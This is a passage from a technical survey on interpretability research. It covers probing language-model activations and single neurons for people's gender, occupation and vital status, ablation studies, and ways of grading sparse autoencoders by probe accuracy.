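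Rare combinations of occupation and gender limit how much balanced data is available. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses biographies of paralegals and attorneys. The training data has 173 male and 973 female paralegals. Keeping equal numbers would leave 346, but the experiment required 1,100, so the paper adds biographies made by changing the gender words in existing ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues report at least 1,000 women and 1,000 men in the training data for each of their 21 occupations. Prost and colleagues count that many in only 17 occupations across the entire dataset, so De-Arteaga and colleagues' balanced set may be difficult to reproduce.

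Studies disagree about how much balancing helps. Orgad and colleagues found a clear improvement from discarding biographies, while Baksi and colleagues found almost no change. Balancing can teach a classifier to ignore "she", but Baksi and colleagues had already deleted the pronouns, which may explain the difference. They suggest that the remaining bias comes from the context in which people's work is described, which balancing does not change.

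Whatever the training data, a nurse probe needs separate scores for at least four groups: female nurses, male nurses, women in other occupations, and men in other occupations. Comparing female and male nurses gives the true positive rate (TPR) gap. Comparing women and men in other occupations shows whether the probe wrongly labels women as nurses more often than it does men, which the TPR gap doesn't measure.

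These scores can be imprecise. The paralegal test set in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* has 48 men and 243 women before editing. If the true rate for both is about 70%, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 14 points, so a measured gap of ten points would be compatible with no gap. Researchers should report group sizes and margins of error along with the scores, and may need to combine several test splits for the rarest groups.

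Swapping pronouns compares two versions of the same biography, so it needs fewer people to detect an effect. For a linear probe with weights w, the swap changes the log-odds of the occupation by

Δ = w·(a_swapped − a_original),

where the two activations come from the same position in the two versions. If Δ is consistently positive for "nurse" when "he" becomes "she", the probe responds to the pronoun, even if the change is too small to alter any predictions.

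A Δ near zero doesn't prove that the probe ignores gender, because swapping pronouns leaves words such as "husband" unchanged. The swap can also make the text unusual, which may affect the model in addition to the change in gender. The correct replacement depends on grammar, since "her" becomes "his" in "her patients" but "him" in "they hired her". Adding swapped copies to the training data balances the pronouns exactly, but doesn't change which occupations the other words are associated with.

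Jourdan and colleagues gave everyone the first name Camille and the same pronouns, which avoided the broken sentences that scrubbing produces. After they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the edited biographies, the gender gap for surgeons shrank considerably, but the gap favouring women in the modelling profession hardly changed. The biographies of female and male models presumably differ in other ways that the classifier could use.

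Another check is to train the occupation probe only on women's biographies and test it on men's. Gender is constant in the training data, so it cannot help the probe distinguish occupations. The men's activations may all be shifted across the probe's threshold, so AUC is a better score here than accuracy because it depends only on how the probe ranks people. If the probe ranks male nurses above male surgeons about as reliably as it ranks female nurses above female surgeons, gender cannot explain its success.

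## Looking for the attribute in single neurons

A probe on a whole layer can combine many weak clues to predict a category, while a probe on one neuron has only a threshold on that neuron's activation and a setting for which side means "yes". If a single-neuron probe separates living people from dead ones, the neuron's activation must differ between the two groups. The neuron may still track a correlate of vital status, such as the period in which someone lived, but the probe did not construct that correlate by combining neurons.

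### Neurons for gender, vital status and occupation

Gurnee and colleagues ran this search on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the passages that end in a person's name. In the largest model they found individual neurons that separate women from men and living people from dead ones, and they compared the best such neuron in each layer. They also identified the top neurons for particular occupations and sports.

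Searching for single neurons fails for some attributes that a larger probe can read. Gurnee and colleagues hoped to find a neuron for falsehood, but probes on a few neurons did poorly at telling true statements from false ones. Accuracy rose with the number of neurons until it reached 90% at about 1,024. They suspect that even this larger probe detected something like confusion at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood.

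To study the effect of model size, they started with probes on 256 neurons and repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, retraining each time, until one was left. In larger models, fewer neurons were enough to predict facts about people, while the number needed for parts of speech changed little. One possible reason is that a model first learns the features that most reduce its training error, so only larger models learn facts about individuals. A probe can also need more neurons in a larger model. For example, a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting.

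Two other differences between the models complicate the result for people. A larger model recalls facts about more people, which should raise the score of a probe of any size, so the evidence for a sparser representation is how little the score falls from 256 neurons to one, not how high the best neuron scores. Pythia 6.9B also has about 43 times as many neurons as Pythia 70M, so one of them is more likely to match a label by chance. Gurnee and colleagues' random-direction baseline doesn't correct for this larger search.

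### Working out what a neuron responds to

The label a researcher uses to find a neuron is only a first guess at what the neuron responds to. The quickest check is to read the passages that activate it most, but they can mislead. When Gurnee and colleagues recorded one neuron of Pythia 70M over ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would miss that the neuron also responds to "prime factors" and many other unrelated phrases.

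A more robust check is to compute the neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary. This showed that most of the "athlete" neurons respond to sport rather than to athletes, and that the hockey neuron apparently responds to Canada. The same check would be useful for vital status, because a "dead" neuron that is also highly active on "1843" and "Victorian" probably tracks the historical period.

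Precision and recall can also suggest whether a neuron responds to something broader or narrower than the label. In Pythia 6.9B, a neuron with high recall but low precision for passive verbs was broader, since it also activates on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles that modify nouns. A neuron with high precision but low recall for verbs was narrower, since it activates on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones.

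These patterns show that the neuron and the label don't match, but they don't explain why. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 hockey players in a dataset are Canadian, compared with 100 of the 4,000 other athletes. A neuron that detects Canadians perfectly would have a recall of 60% and a precision of 86% on the hockey task. Its F1 would be 0.71, against 0.33 for always answering yes. The neuron detects nationality, but its low recall could be mistaken for a sign that it detects a particular kind of hockey player.

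Low precision can also mean either that a neuron tracks a broader category or that it responds to several unrelated things. All the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words such as "social security" had higher recall than precision, and they also responded to many unrelated phrases. For a politician neuron, reading the false positives would help distinguish the two cases. If they are mostly journalists in political news, the neuron probably tracks politics.

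One can also examine which words a neuron makes more or less likely, by multiplying its output weights by the matrix that turns the last layer's activation into scores for the next token. Veloso and Schütze (2026) did this for gender in *GKnow* and found a neuron in layer 31 of OLMo 7B whose output weights favour "spokesman" and "handsome" and disfavour "she", "her" and "woman". The neuron contributed to pronoun predictions whether the prompt gave a name, a word like "sister" or a stereotyped occupation like "nurse". Because it acts so directly on word choice, it may help produce gendered words without being where the model stores a person's gender.

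### When one neuron is not enough

Sometimes a few neurons together predict an attribute well when no single neuron does. Superposition can cause this. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" and to many other phrases. Few of those other phrases activate all three strongly, so adding the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed.

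Composition can produce the same scores without any superposition, when a category combines several attributes that each have a dedicated neuron. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player. Suppose that half the people in a dataset are alive, half are women and a fifth play soccer, all independently, so that 5% are living female soccer players. Suppose also that the model has a perfect neuron for each attribute, with an activation of 1 when the attribute is present and 0 when it is absent.

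| Neurons used | Answer "yes" when | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living | it is 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Soccer | it is 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Soccer and female | the sum is 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Soccer, female and living | the sum is 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best single neuron does badly and three neurons do perfectly, although each neuron has exactly one meaning.

A broad category can also be a union of narrower ones. If a model has separate neurons for different sports, a probe for athletes has to use several of them. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this can be distinguished from superposition by checking which neurons activate together. Neurons in superposition activate together, whereas text about an athlete would normally activate only the neuron for that athlete's sport.

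That check doesn't work for the living female soccer player, who activates all three clean neurons at once. A better test is to try each neuron on other people. A clean "living" neuron should also separate living men from dead men, and living singers from dead singers. The example assumes that all three neurons are in the same layer, a simplification that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

### Ablating one neuron

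Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating single neurons had very little effect on how well the model classified people by gender, occupation or vital status after seeing a few solved examples. Either the model had already computed the attribute before those neurons, or other neurons made up for the missing one.

Ablating many neurons together would help decide between these explanations. If the neurons only respond to a fact the model has already computed, removing more of them should still have little effect. If they back one another up, the effect should grow with the number removed. A sparse probe is poor at finding all the backups, because adding a duplicate of a neuron already in the probe barely improves the score. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the neurons a probe selects and repeating the search.

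Their results for other features show why the negative finding is weak evidence that the model doesn't use these neurons. They found neurons that activate almost only in French text, and ablating one in Pythia 70M raised the model's prediction error on French by 8% on average. Ablating one in Pythia 6.9B raised it by 0.2%. In a model with half a million neurons, even a neuron with an apparently clear function may have little effect alone.

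### Ablating groups of gender neurons

Veloso and Schütze ablated larger groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to test whether one can remove gender stereotypes without damaging what they call factual gender, the gender that belongs to a word's definition. The model should continue "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she" because of what "sister" means. If it also continues "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she", it is relying on a stereotype.

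They used prompts about stereotypes to find the neurons that contributed most to the predicted gender, then set the top 10 or top 50 to zero. The table gives the average probability of each kind of answer, in per cent:

| Prompt | Answer | No ablation | 10 neurons | 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Expected gender | 67.7 | 63.6 | 47.0 |
| Stereotyped | Opposite gender | 28.9 | 26.4 | 23.8 |
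| Stereotyped | Neutral word | 3.4 | 10.0 | 29.2 |
| Factual | Expected gender | 91.5 | 90.1 | 79.9 |
| Factual | Opposite gender | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.4 |
| Factual | Neutral word | 1.3 | 2.0 | 7.8 |

Ablating 50 neurons weakened the stereotypes but also made the model worse at factual gender. Veloso and Schütze conclude that the two are severely entangled and that ablation is an unreliable way to remove bias. They warn that a benchmark containing only stereotyped prompts would make the ablation look successful.

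On the stereotyped prompts, all the lost probability went to neutral words such as "they" and "person", and words for the opposite gender also became less likely. So these neurons seem to promote gendered answers in general, not just the stereotyped ones used to find them. Some entanglement is unsurprising, because the model has to produce the same words, such as "she" or "female", whether it infers gender from "nurse" or from "sister". It could make these inferences differently and still use the same neurons to express the result.

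The damage grew with the number of neurons, as expected if they can compensate for one another. But this doesn't settle the question about the Pythia neurons, because Veloso and Schütze chose neurons for their effect on the output, whereas Gurnee and colleagues chose them for how well they predict a label.

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for feminine, masculine and gender-neutral neurons in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It selects neurons that are clearly more active on sentences of one category than on the other two, then asks the models to rewrite sentences in a target gender while masking the neurons for the other two categories. If the neurons control gendered wording, words of the target gender should become more common, or at least no rarer.

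You and colleagues compared their selection method with two existing ones. LAPE looks for neurons that tend to activate for only one category. sNeuron-TST takes the most active neurons for each category and discards those that overlap. On the larger of their two datasets, the share of target-gender words changed by these numbers of percentage points:

| Model and target | You and colleagues | LAPE | sNeuron-TST |
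|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, feminine | +0.17 | −4.00 | −3.80 |
| Qwen, masculine | +0.02 | −2.03 | +0.17 |
| Qwen, neutral | +0.22 | +5.81 | +3.40 |
| Llama, feminine | +0.89 | −0.19 | −4.37 |
| Llama, masculine | +0.33 | −1.65 | −2.37 |
| Llama, neutral | −0.31 | −0.63 | −10.42 |

You et al. describe their method as the more precise one because it rarely shifts words in the wrong direction. That is true, but a method that masked nothing would also avoid unwanted changes, and the shifts here are tiny. For 20-word sentences, an increase of 0.17 points is one extra feminine word in about 29 sentences.

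Human ratings are more favourable. Two annotators judged that 85% and 87% of the rewritten sentences had the right gender without masking, and 99% and 94% with it. One of them also judged that fewer sentences kept their meaning with masking (86%, down from 93%). The gain in correct gender is hard to reconcile with the word counts for Qwen. Correcting one sentence in ten means changing at least one word per ten sentences, or about 0.5 points if the sentences have 20 words.

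On the same dataset, most of the neurons that You and colleagues selected were in the first three layers. A model has done little processing by that depth, so these neurons probably detect individual words such as "she" and "actress". The OLMo neuron in layer 31 instead affects which words the model outputs. A probe at a surname is meant to find neurons that track the gender of the person named, and it isn't clear that either kind does. A report of "gender neurons" should therefore state the layer, the token and the selection method.

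### Neurons compared with autoencoder latents

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they considered individual neurons too tangled to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, dispute this. They tested how few neurons account for a model's choice of verb, as when "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" instead of "has". Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. They estimated each neuron's contribution to m as

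(a − a′) × ∂m/∂a,

where a is the neuron's activation on the sentence, a′ is its activation when the subject changes from plural to singular or the reverse, and ∂m/∂a is the estimated effect on m of a small change in the activation.

They kept the neurons with the largest contributions and set all the others to their average activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of m, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of autoencoder latents had to be about the same size. Results on two Gemma 2 models were similar.

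Arora and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier work partly to how a neuron was defined. Earlier comparisons used the numbers a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. Using the activations inside the layer, just after the nonlinear step, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Gurnee and colleagues probed these same units. A better method of estimating the contributions closed the remaining gap between neurons and latents.

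The result concerns grammar, so it doesn't show that neurons are as good as latents for occupation or vital status. Even if a task needs few neurons, some of them may be hard to interpret. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with large contributions, then hand-picked 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful.

Some single neurons had large effects. Changing the activation of one neuron associated with capitals made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions about state capitals. This contrasts with the negative result of Gurnee and colleagues, perhaps partly because the neurons were chosen differently. Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that contribute to the answer, while a probe finds neurons that predict a label, and those may not affect the answer.

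Arora and colleagues also combined the two approaches by measuring how well a neuron's contribution, instead of its activation, predicts a label. They tested this on addition problems, using the last digit of the sum as the label. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron whose contribution separated sums ending in that digit from the rest, with an AUC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The neurons' automatically generated descriptions usually did not mention this role. For example, the description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 mentioned years in discussions of US presidents.

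One could do the same for vital status by asking a model whether each person is alive and ranking neurons by how well their contributions separate the living from the dead. Unlike an ordinary probe, this ranking would favour neurons that affect the answer. It would also select neurons in the last layers that merely make the word "dead" more likely, so the researcher would still need to check what activates each neuron.

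## Grading sparse autoencoders with these tasks

Searching for the best single unit is also a way to grade sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder that has separated the model's features should need at most a few latents to predict whether a person is a politician, a woman or dead. Researchers can score the best latent for each of many categories and compare autoencoders by their average scores.

Because the model's features may not match the labels, a high score for a latent is easier to interpret than a low one. If no latent predicts "researcher", the autoencoder may have failed to separate the feature, the model may lack the information, or the model may group people differently. If a logistic regression on the full activation also fails, the autoencoder is probably not at fault. If the regression succeeds, the problem could be either the autoencoder or the choice of category.

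A latent can also predict a label by activating when the label is false. Most people in the news are alive, so a latent that is rarely active seems more likely to track death than life. A probe can give such a latent a negative weight, so the reversal doesn't affect the score. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the latent that best separates male from female historical figures activates on references to women.

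### Probe loss

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues proposed a score of this kind, called probe loss, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of GPT-4 and GPT-2 small. Their design, called TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest latents at each token and sets the others to zero, instead of penalising the total size of the latents.

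To compute probe loss, they take 61 yes-or-no tasks and fit a separate logistic regression to every latent for every task. Each regression has one input, the value of the latent. They then keep the lowest cross-entropy that any latent achieves on the task:

loss = min over i, w, b of −(1/N) Σ [y ln p_i + (1 − y) ln(1 − p_i)], where p_i = sigmoid(w z_i + b).

Here z_i is the value of latent i on a text, y is the text's label (1 or 0), and the sum runs over the N texts. The published equation omits the minus sign, but without it the minimum would select the worst probe instead of the best.

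The value z_i is the one the latent has before the autoencoder sets the smaller latents to zero. At that stage, z_i = e_i·(x − c), where x is the model's activation, e_i is a list of weights for latent i, and c is a constant vector. Substituting this into the probe gives

w z_i + b = (w e_i)·x + constant.

The probe is an ordinary linear probe on the activation, except that its direction must be one the autoencoder has learned. Training sets only the probe's scale and threshold.

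So a latent can score well without ever being active. Suppose a latent's value is always close to 0.9 for politicians and 0.5 for everyone else, but a latent needs a value of at least 2 to be among the largest at a token. This latent separates the two groups almost perfectly, yet the autoencoder always sets it to zero. Probe loss therefore tests the directions the autoencoder has learned more than the sparse code it produces.

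Eight of the 61 tasks use the Wikidata datasets of Gurnee and colleagues. They cover vital status, gender, and the occupations journalist, athlete, actor, politician, singer and researcher. Another 21 tasks concern compound words such as "social security", and nine involve identifying the language of a text. The rest include news topics, ethics, grammar and common sense. The average loss is therefore a weak measure of how well an autoencoder captures facts about people. Lowering the loss by 0.1 on all eight Wikidata tasks would lower the average by only 0.013.

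Gao and colleagues list the tasks but not the share of positive examples in each. If they kept the original shares, guessing the base rate would give a loss of 0.69 on vital status and gender but 0.45 on each occupation, which would make the average loss hard to compare with chance. They also used a context of 64 tokens throughout, while the Wikidata passages are 128 tokens long and end with the name. If they shortened the passages to fit, they would have had to cut from the beginning to keep the name.

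Using single coordinates of GPT-4's residual stream instead of latents gave a loss of 0.600. On balanced tasks, a probe that was always 71% confident and right 71% of the time would get this loss. The autoencoders did better. However, this baseline is weak because individual coordinates have no special meaning, and single neurons would be harder to beat.

Probe loss also improved during the training of the GPT-4 autoencoders, which used no labels. This is fairly good evidence that the autoencoders were learning directions related to the categories. The number of latents stays fixed during training, so having more latents to choose from cannot explain the improvement.

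On GPT-2 small, autoencoders with more latents generally had a lower probe loss. Chance could explain part of this, because a larger set of directions is more likely to include a good one. The effect should be modest, though. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, the best of 2,048 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with any given direction, where 1 is a perfect match, and the best of 131,072 has a similarity of about 0.17. Testing randomly initialised autoencoders of the same sizes would show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

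As Gao and colleagues increased the number of latents active at each token, probe loss first improved and then got worse. It was worse at 512 active latents, not far below the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. With so many latents allowed, training does little to keep each one from activating often, and many become active on a large share of tokens.

Gao and colleagues call the measure "quite noisy" and recommend using more and better tasks. They also acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Others have used it outside language models. For example, *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) includes probe loss in its evaluation of an autoencoder shared between image and text models.

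### The occupation tasks in SAEBench

The sparse-probing test in SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The occupation tasks come from *Bias in Bios*, and the other datasets cover product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, all cut to 128 tokens.

For each task, Karvonen and colleagues average each latent's values over the text, choose the latent whose mean differs most between the two classes, and measure the accuracy of a logistic regression trained on that latent. They repeat this with two and five latents but focus on the results for one. Unlike probe loss, this test uses the latents' values after the autoencoder has made them sparse, so a latent that is never active gets no credit.

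The sparse-probing tasks don't include gender or vital status. Gender appears in two of the benchmark's other tests, one that removes latents and one that edits them to change a model's answers about Nobel laureates.

The occupation tasks use at most five occupations at a time, so at least a fifth of the examples are positive. The test classes are presumably balanced, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy, because single coordinates of the residual stream averaged only 65% on Gemma-2-2B, the main model tested. If only a fifth of the test texts were positive, always answering "no" would be 80% accurate.

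An accuracy well above 65% still doesn't show that a latent tracks the occupation. Suppose a latent responds only to "she". It would be active for about 91% of the nurses in *Bias in Bios*. If 45% of the people in the other occupations are women, it would be inactive for 55% of them, and its accuracy on a balanced nurse task would be

(91% + 55%)/2 = 73%.

This is about as high as the 72% average that Korznikov and colleagues found for fully trained autoencoders on a set of tasks that included occupations. Scoring women and men separately would reveal such a latent.

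Scores can also depend on whether the biographies still include the opening sentence, which states the occupation. If they do, a latent for the word "nurse" could score well on the nurse task without tracking anything about the person. The text field of the Hugging Face copy lacks that sentence, but Karvonen and colleagues do not mention removing it when they describe the test.

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven kinds of autoencoder. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns general and specific latents at the same time, did best on sparse probing among those with 65,000 latents and 40 to 200 active per token. But the highest single-latent scores overall came from ReLU autoencoders, the standard design, with more than 200 active latents per token. ReLU autoencoders were also the worst at reconstructing the model's activations, so good reconstruction is a poor guide to how well a latent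 will predict an occupation.

The scores behind these rankings differed only slightly across designs, sizes and levels of sparsity. The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the size of the test sets, because all 35 tasks come from five datasets and a different set of categories could change the ranking. With 1,000 test texts, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 75% is about 2.7 percentage points on one task, but only about half a point on an average over 35 independent tasks.

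Scores also depend on the language model. The Matryoshka autoencoder's advantage in removing unwanted attributes such as gender did not appear on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent professions and demographic attributes only weakly. If so, a low score on a small model may be due more to the model than to the autoencoder.

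### When a latent covers only part of a category

Even an autoencoder that has learned about politicians may have no single latent for all of them. One reason is feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder divides a general latent into several specific ones. It might have one latent for American senators and another for British ministers.

Feature absorption arises when one category implies another. Every senator is a politician, so a passage about a senator should activate both a "senator" latent and a "politician" latent. The autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by activating only the "senator" latent and using it to represent both categories.

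To see how, let d_s and d_p be the directions that the two latents add to the reconstruction. Assume that both have length 1, that they are at right angles, and that each latent has an activation of a. The reconstruction then contains

a·d_s + a·d_p,

and the latents contribute 2a to the penalty. The autoencoder can produce the same sum with one latent whose direction is (d_s + d_p)/√2 and whose activation is √2·a. The penalty falls from 2a to about 1.41a, and the reconstruction is unchanged. The "politician" latent is now active for every politician except senators.

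Karvonen and colleagues describe the same pattern for spelling, where a latent for words starting with "s" might activate on 95% of them but not on an arbitrary 5%. Someone who inspected only the texts that activate the latent would not notice the missing 5%.

Splitting and absorption affect the scores differently. In the example below, half the people in the test set are politicians, and the latents are active only for politicians.

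| Latents for politicians | Politicians found by the best latent | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for all politicians | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One latent for each of five equal groups | 20% | 60% | 0.62 |
| One general latent, with senators (30%) absorbed | 70% | 85% | 0.35 |
| None (guessing) | – | 50% | 0.69 |

The autoencoder in the second row divides politicians into finer groups than the labels do, but its best single latent classifies them with accuracy close to chance. A probe on all five latents would be 100% accurate. Probe loss might penalise this autoencoder less than the table suggests, because the "senator" latent could have a slightly higher value for other politicians before the autoencoder sets it to zero.

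Researchers can detect splitting by adding latents to the probe one at a time. Karvonen and colleagues count a new latent as part of a split category if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. With the five equal groups, F1 rises from 0.33 to 0.57, 0.75, 0.89 and finally 1, so all five latents qualify. However, a latent for a correlated property, such as election news, could also raise F1. A researcher would need to rule this out and check that the additional latents are active for different politicians.

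To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues first train an ordinary probe on the model's activations and use its direction, p, as the true direction of the category. They then calculate how much of that direction each latent supplies when the probe correctly detects the category. For a latent with activation a_i and direction d_i, the contribution is a_i(d_i·p). If M is the total from the category's main latents and A is the total from other latents that make up for a shortfall, the absorption score is

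A/(A + M).

If the "politician" latent supplies 1 unit for a senator and the "senator" latent supplies 3, the score is 0.75.

They apply this measure of absorption to the first letters of words. It would be harder to use for occupations, because a word's first letter is never in doubt, but a probe for politicians may have learned a direction that also includes political news in general. A latent for election coverage would then supply part of that direction and be counted as absorbing the category, even if no absorption had occurred. The probe would first have to pass the checks for correlated properties.

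In the SAEBench results, absorption worsened as autoencoders grew, though only slightly for the Matryoshka design. Allowing more latents to be active reduced it, as expected if sparsity pressure causes absorption. This may partly explain why ReLU autoencoders with more than 200 active latents did so well on single-latent probing.

### Probes on many latents

If splitting and absorption were the only problems, a probe that could use enough latents should do well. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on 16 and 128 latents, using autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-9B. Of their 113 yes-or-no tasks, 15 concern attributes of people. Nine of these use the Wikidata sets, three are about whether a historical figure is male, American or a politician, and three are about which sport an athlete plays. The tasks do not include *Bias in Bios*.

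They compared the autoencoder probes with five methods that use the model's activations directly:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the main directions in which the activations vary
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training texts
- boosted decision trees
- a small neural network

For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. Choosing the best probes by their test scores could be misleading, since someone choosing a probe wouldn't know those scores. They followed this procedure once with only the five ordinary methods and once with the autoencoder probes added. The difference in test AUC shows whether adding the autoencoder probes helps.

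With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an autoencoder probe performed best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding these probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Only those 14 tasks could have changed the average, so the autoencoder probes must have scored slightly lower on them on average than the methods they replaced.

Some of this may be due to the selection procedure. The six autoencoder probes came from three sizes of autoencoder and two numbers of latents, and each extra probe raises the chance that one does well on the validation data by luck. But the ordinary methods also did better in a direct comparison of test scores.

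Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions in which autoencoders might have an advantage. If latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses them should need fewer examples and be less affected by label errors. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and mislabeled up to half of the training examples. The autoencoder probes did not improve the average in any of these conditions.

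These results measure an autoencoder's usefulness, not whether it has found the model's features. Even if an autoencoder had a perfect latent for politicians, a logistic regression with enough data could match it by learning the same direction from the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. Their results are evidence against using an autoencoder to classify people, but weaker evidence about whether a "politician" latent exists.

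The three evaluations also give different answers about which autoencoders are best for probing:

| Evaluation | More latents in total | More latents active per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Generally better | Better at first, then worse |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Little difference | Moderate numbers often best |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Little difference | Better |

Differences in method may explain some of this. Gao and colleagues use values from before the latents become sparse, so their measure is probably less sensitive to splitting and absorption, which tend to get worse as an autoencoder grows. In the other two evaluations, these problems may cancel out the benefit of having more latents to choose from. The evaluations also use different models and tokens, so this explanation needs a direct test.

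### Changing the names

A latent that tracks an attribute should still track it when the texts change. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, including the three about historical figures. For those three, they altered the form of the names or replaced the figures with cartoon characters. A probe on the latents of one autoencoder often lost more accuracy than an ordinary logistic regression. Identifying politicians was one of the tasks on which the autoencoder probe did poorly.

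They considered two explanations. The probe might be using latents unrelated to the task, or the relevant latents might be too narrow to work on the new texts. To test the first, they took the eight latents with the largest mean differences for three of the tasks, had one language model describe each latent and another rank the descriptions by relevance. They then removed the least relevant latents from the probe.

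Pruning from eight latents to one raised the AUC on the new texts by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. For politicians, the paper's February 2025 text reports that the AUC increased by 0.077 after pruning, but it also concludes that all eight latents are necessary and contrasts this result with the other two. The conclusion and the contrast make sense only if the AUC fell, so "increases" is probably a mistake. If the AUC did fall, the information about politicians was spread over several latents, as expected from feature splitting.

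The gains from pruning were much smaller than the losses from changing the texts, which favours the second explanation. In the "living room" task, for example, one latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. It was active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one, so it tracked the wording more than the idea of a living room. A similar test for a politician latent would be to write the same names in another alphabet.

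A latent's description can be misleading even when the latent predicts the label well. In a task about whether a place is in Italy, the best latent had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. Someone searching the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it, and the same could happen to someone looking for a latent for nurses.

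Latents can also reveal faults in a dataset. One latent distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but was active mainly on punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the last token of each text and found that ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. They could find the same fault without an autoencoder by applying the ordinary probe to other text and seeing which tokens scored highest. Biographies may be worth checking for similar differences, especially when the probe uses only the last token.

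Label errors are harder to deal with, because they lower the score of a latent that classifies the text correctly. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical text but often disagreed with the labels. They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the original label for 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent agreed with the majority more often than the ordinary probe did.

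This is weaker evidence for the latent than it appears. A classifier that reproduced every original label would score 0% on the disputed sentences, while random guessing would score 50%, so a probe that fits the original labels less closely has an advantage on these sentences. Across all the sentences, the latent and the ordinary probe matched the majority view about equally often. The same caution applies to an occupation latent that disagrees with *Bias in Bios* about a professor who is also a physician. Evaluating that latent would require reading a sample of all the biographies, including those where it agrees with the label.

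### Replies and later tests

Subhash and Josh, the lead authors, changed their minds during this work. They first published a favourable account online, claiming in its title that autoencoder probing was good for "absolutely something". They later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative". Ordinary logistic regression turned out to work as well in the case studies that had most excited them.

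Kantamneni and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by Bricken and colleagues in which autoencoder probes did slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting text about biological weapons. That study used one dataset and took each latent's maximum over the whole text instead of its value at the last token. For the ordinary probe, it took the maximum of each residual stream coordinate, which works badly because those coordinates are not individually meaningful.

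To make a fairer comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues trained an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to use. If x_t is the activation at token t, the probe's score for the text is

Σ_t α_t (x_t·v), where α_t = e^(x_t·q) / Σ_s e^(x_s·q).

The vector q sets the weight of each token, and v determines what the probe reads from that token. In a nurse's biography, the probe could give most of the weight to "ward" and "patients" and almost none to the final full stop.

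| Autoencoder probe | Ordinary probes | Tasks won by the autoencoder probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and learned weights | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent advantage of using all the tokens therefore disappeared when the ordinary probe could use them too. The percentages correspond to only 1, 9 and 4 tasks out of 46, although Kantamneni and colleagues describe using 60.

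A 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues also favoured autoencoders. It used every latent, combined their activations across tokens, and recorded only whether each latent was active. Kantamneni and colleagues object that the study's ordinary probes used a single token. In their own tests, reducing latents to active or inactive did not help much.

Newer designs might still do better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* says it is reasonable to keep working on more ambitious autoencoders, but that this is different from believing the current ones are very good.

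None of these comparisons can show directly whether an autoencoder has found a model's real features, because no one has a list of those features. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest using small models whose features are better understood, such as models trained on board games. For facts about people, one could train autoencoders on the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on varied biographies of invented people. In those models, a probe can recover a person's employer from the activations at the person's name, so if an autoencoder had no latents for employers, the reason could not be that the information was missing.

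## Removing an attribute to see what depends on it

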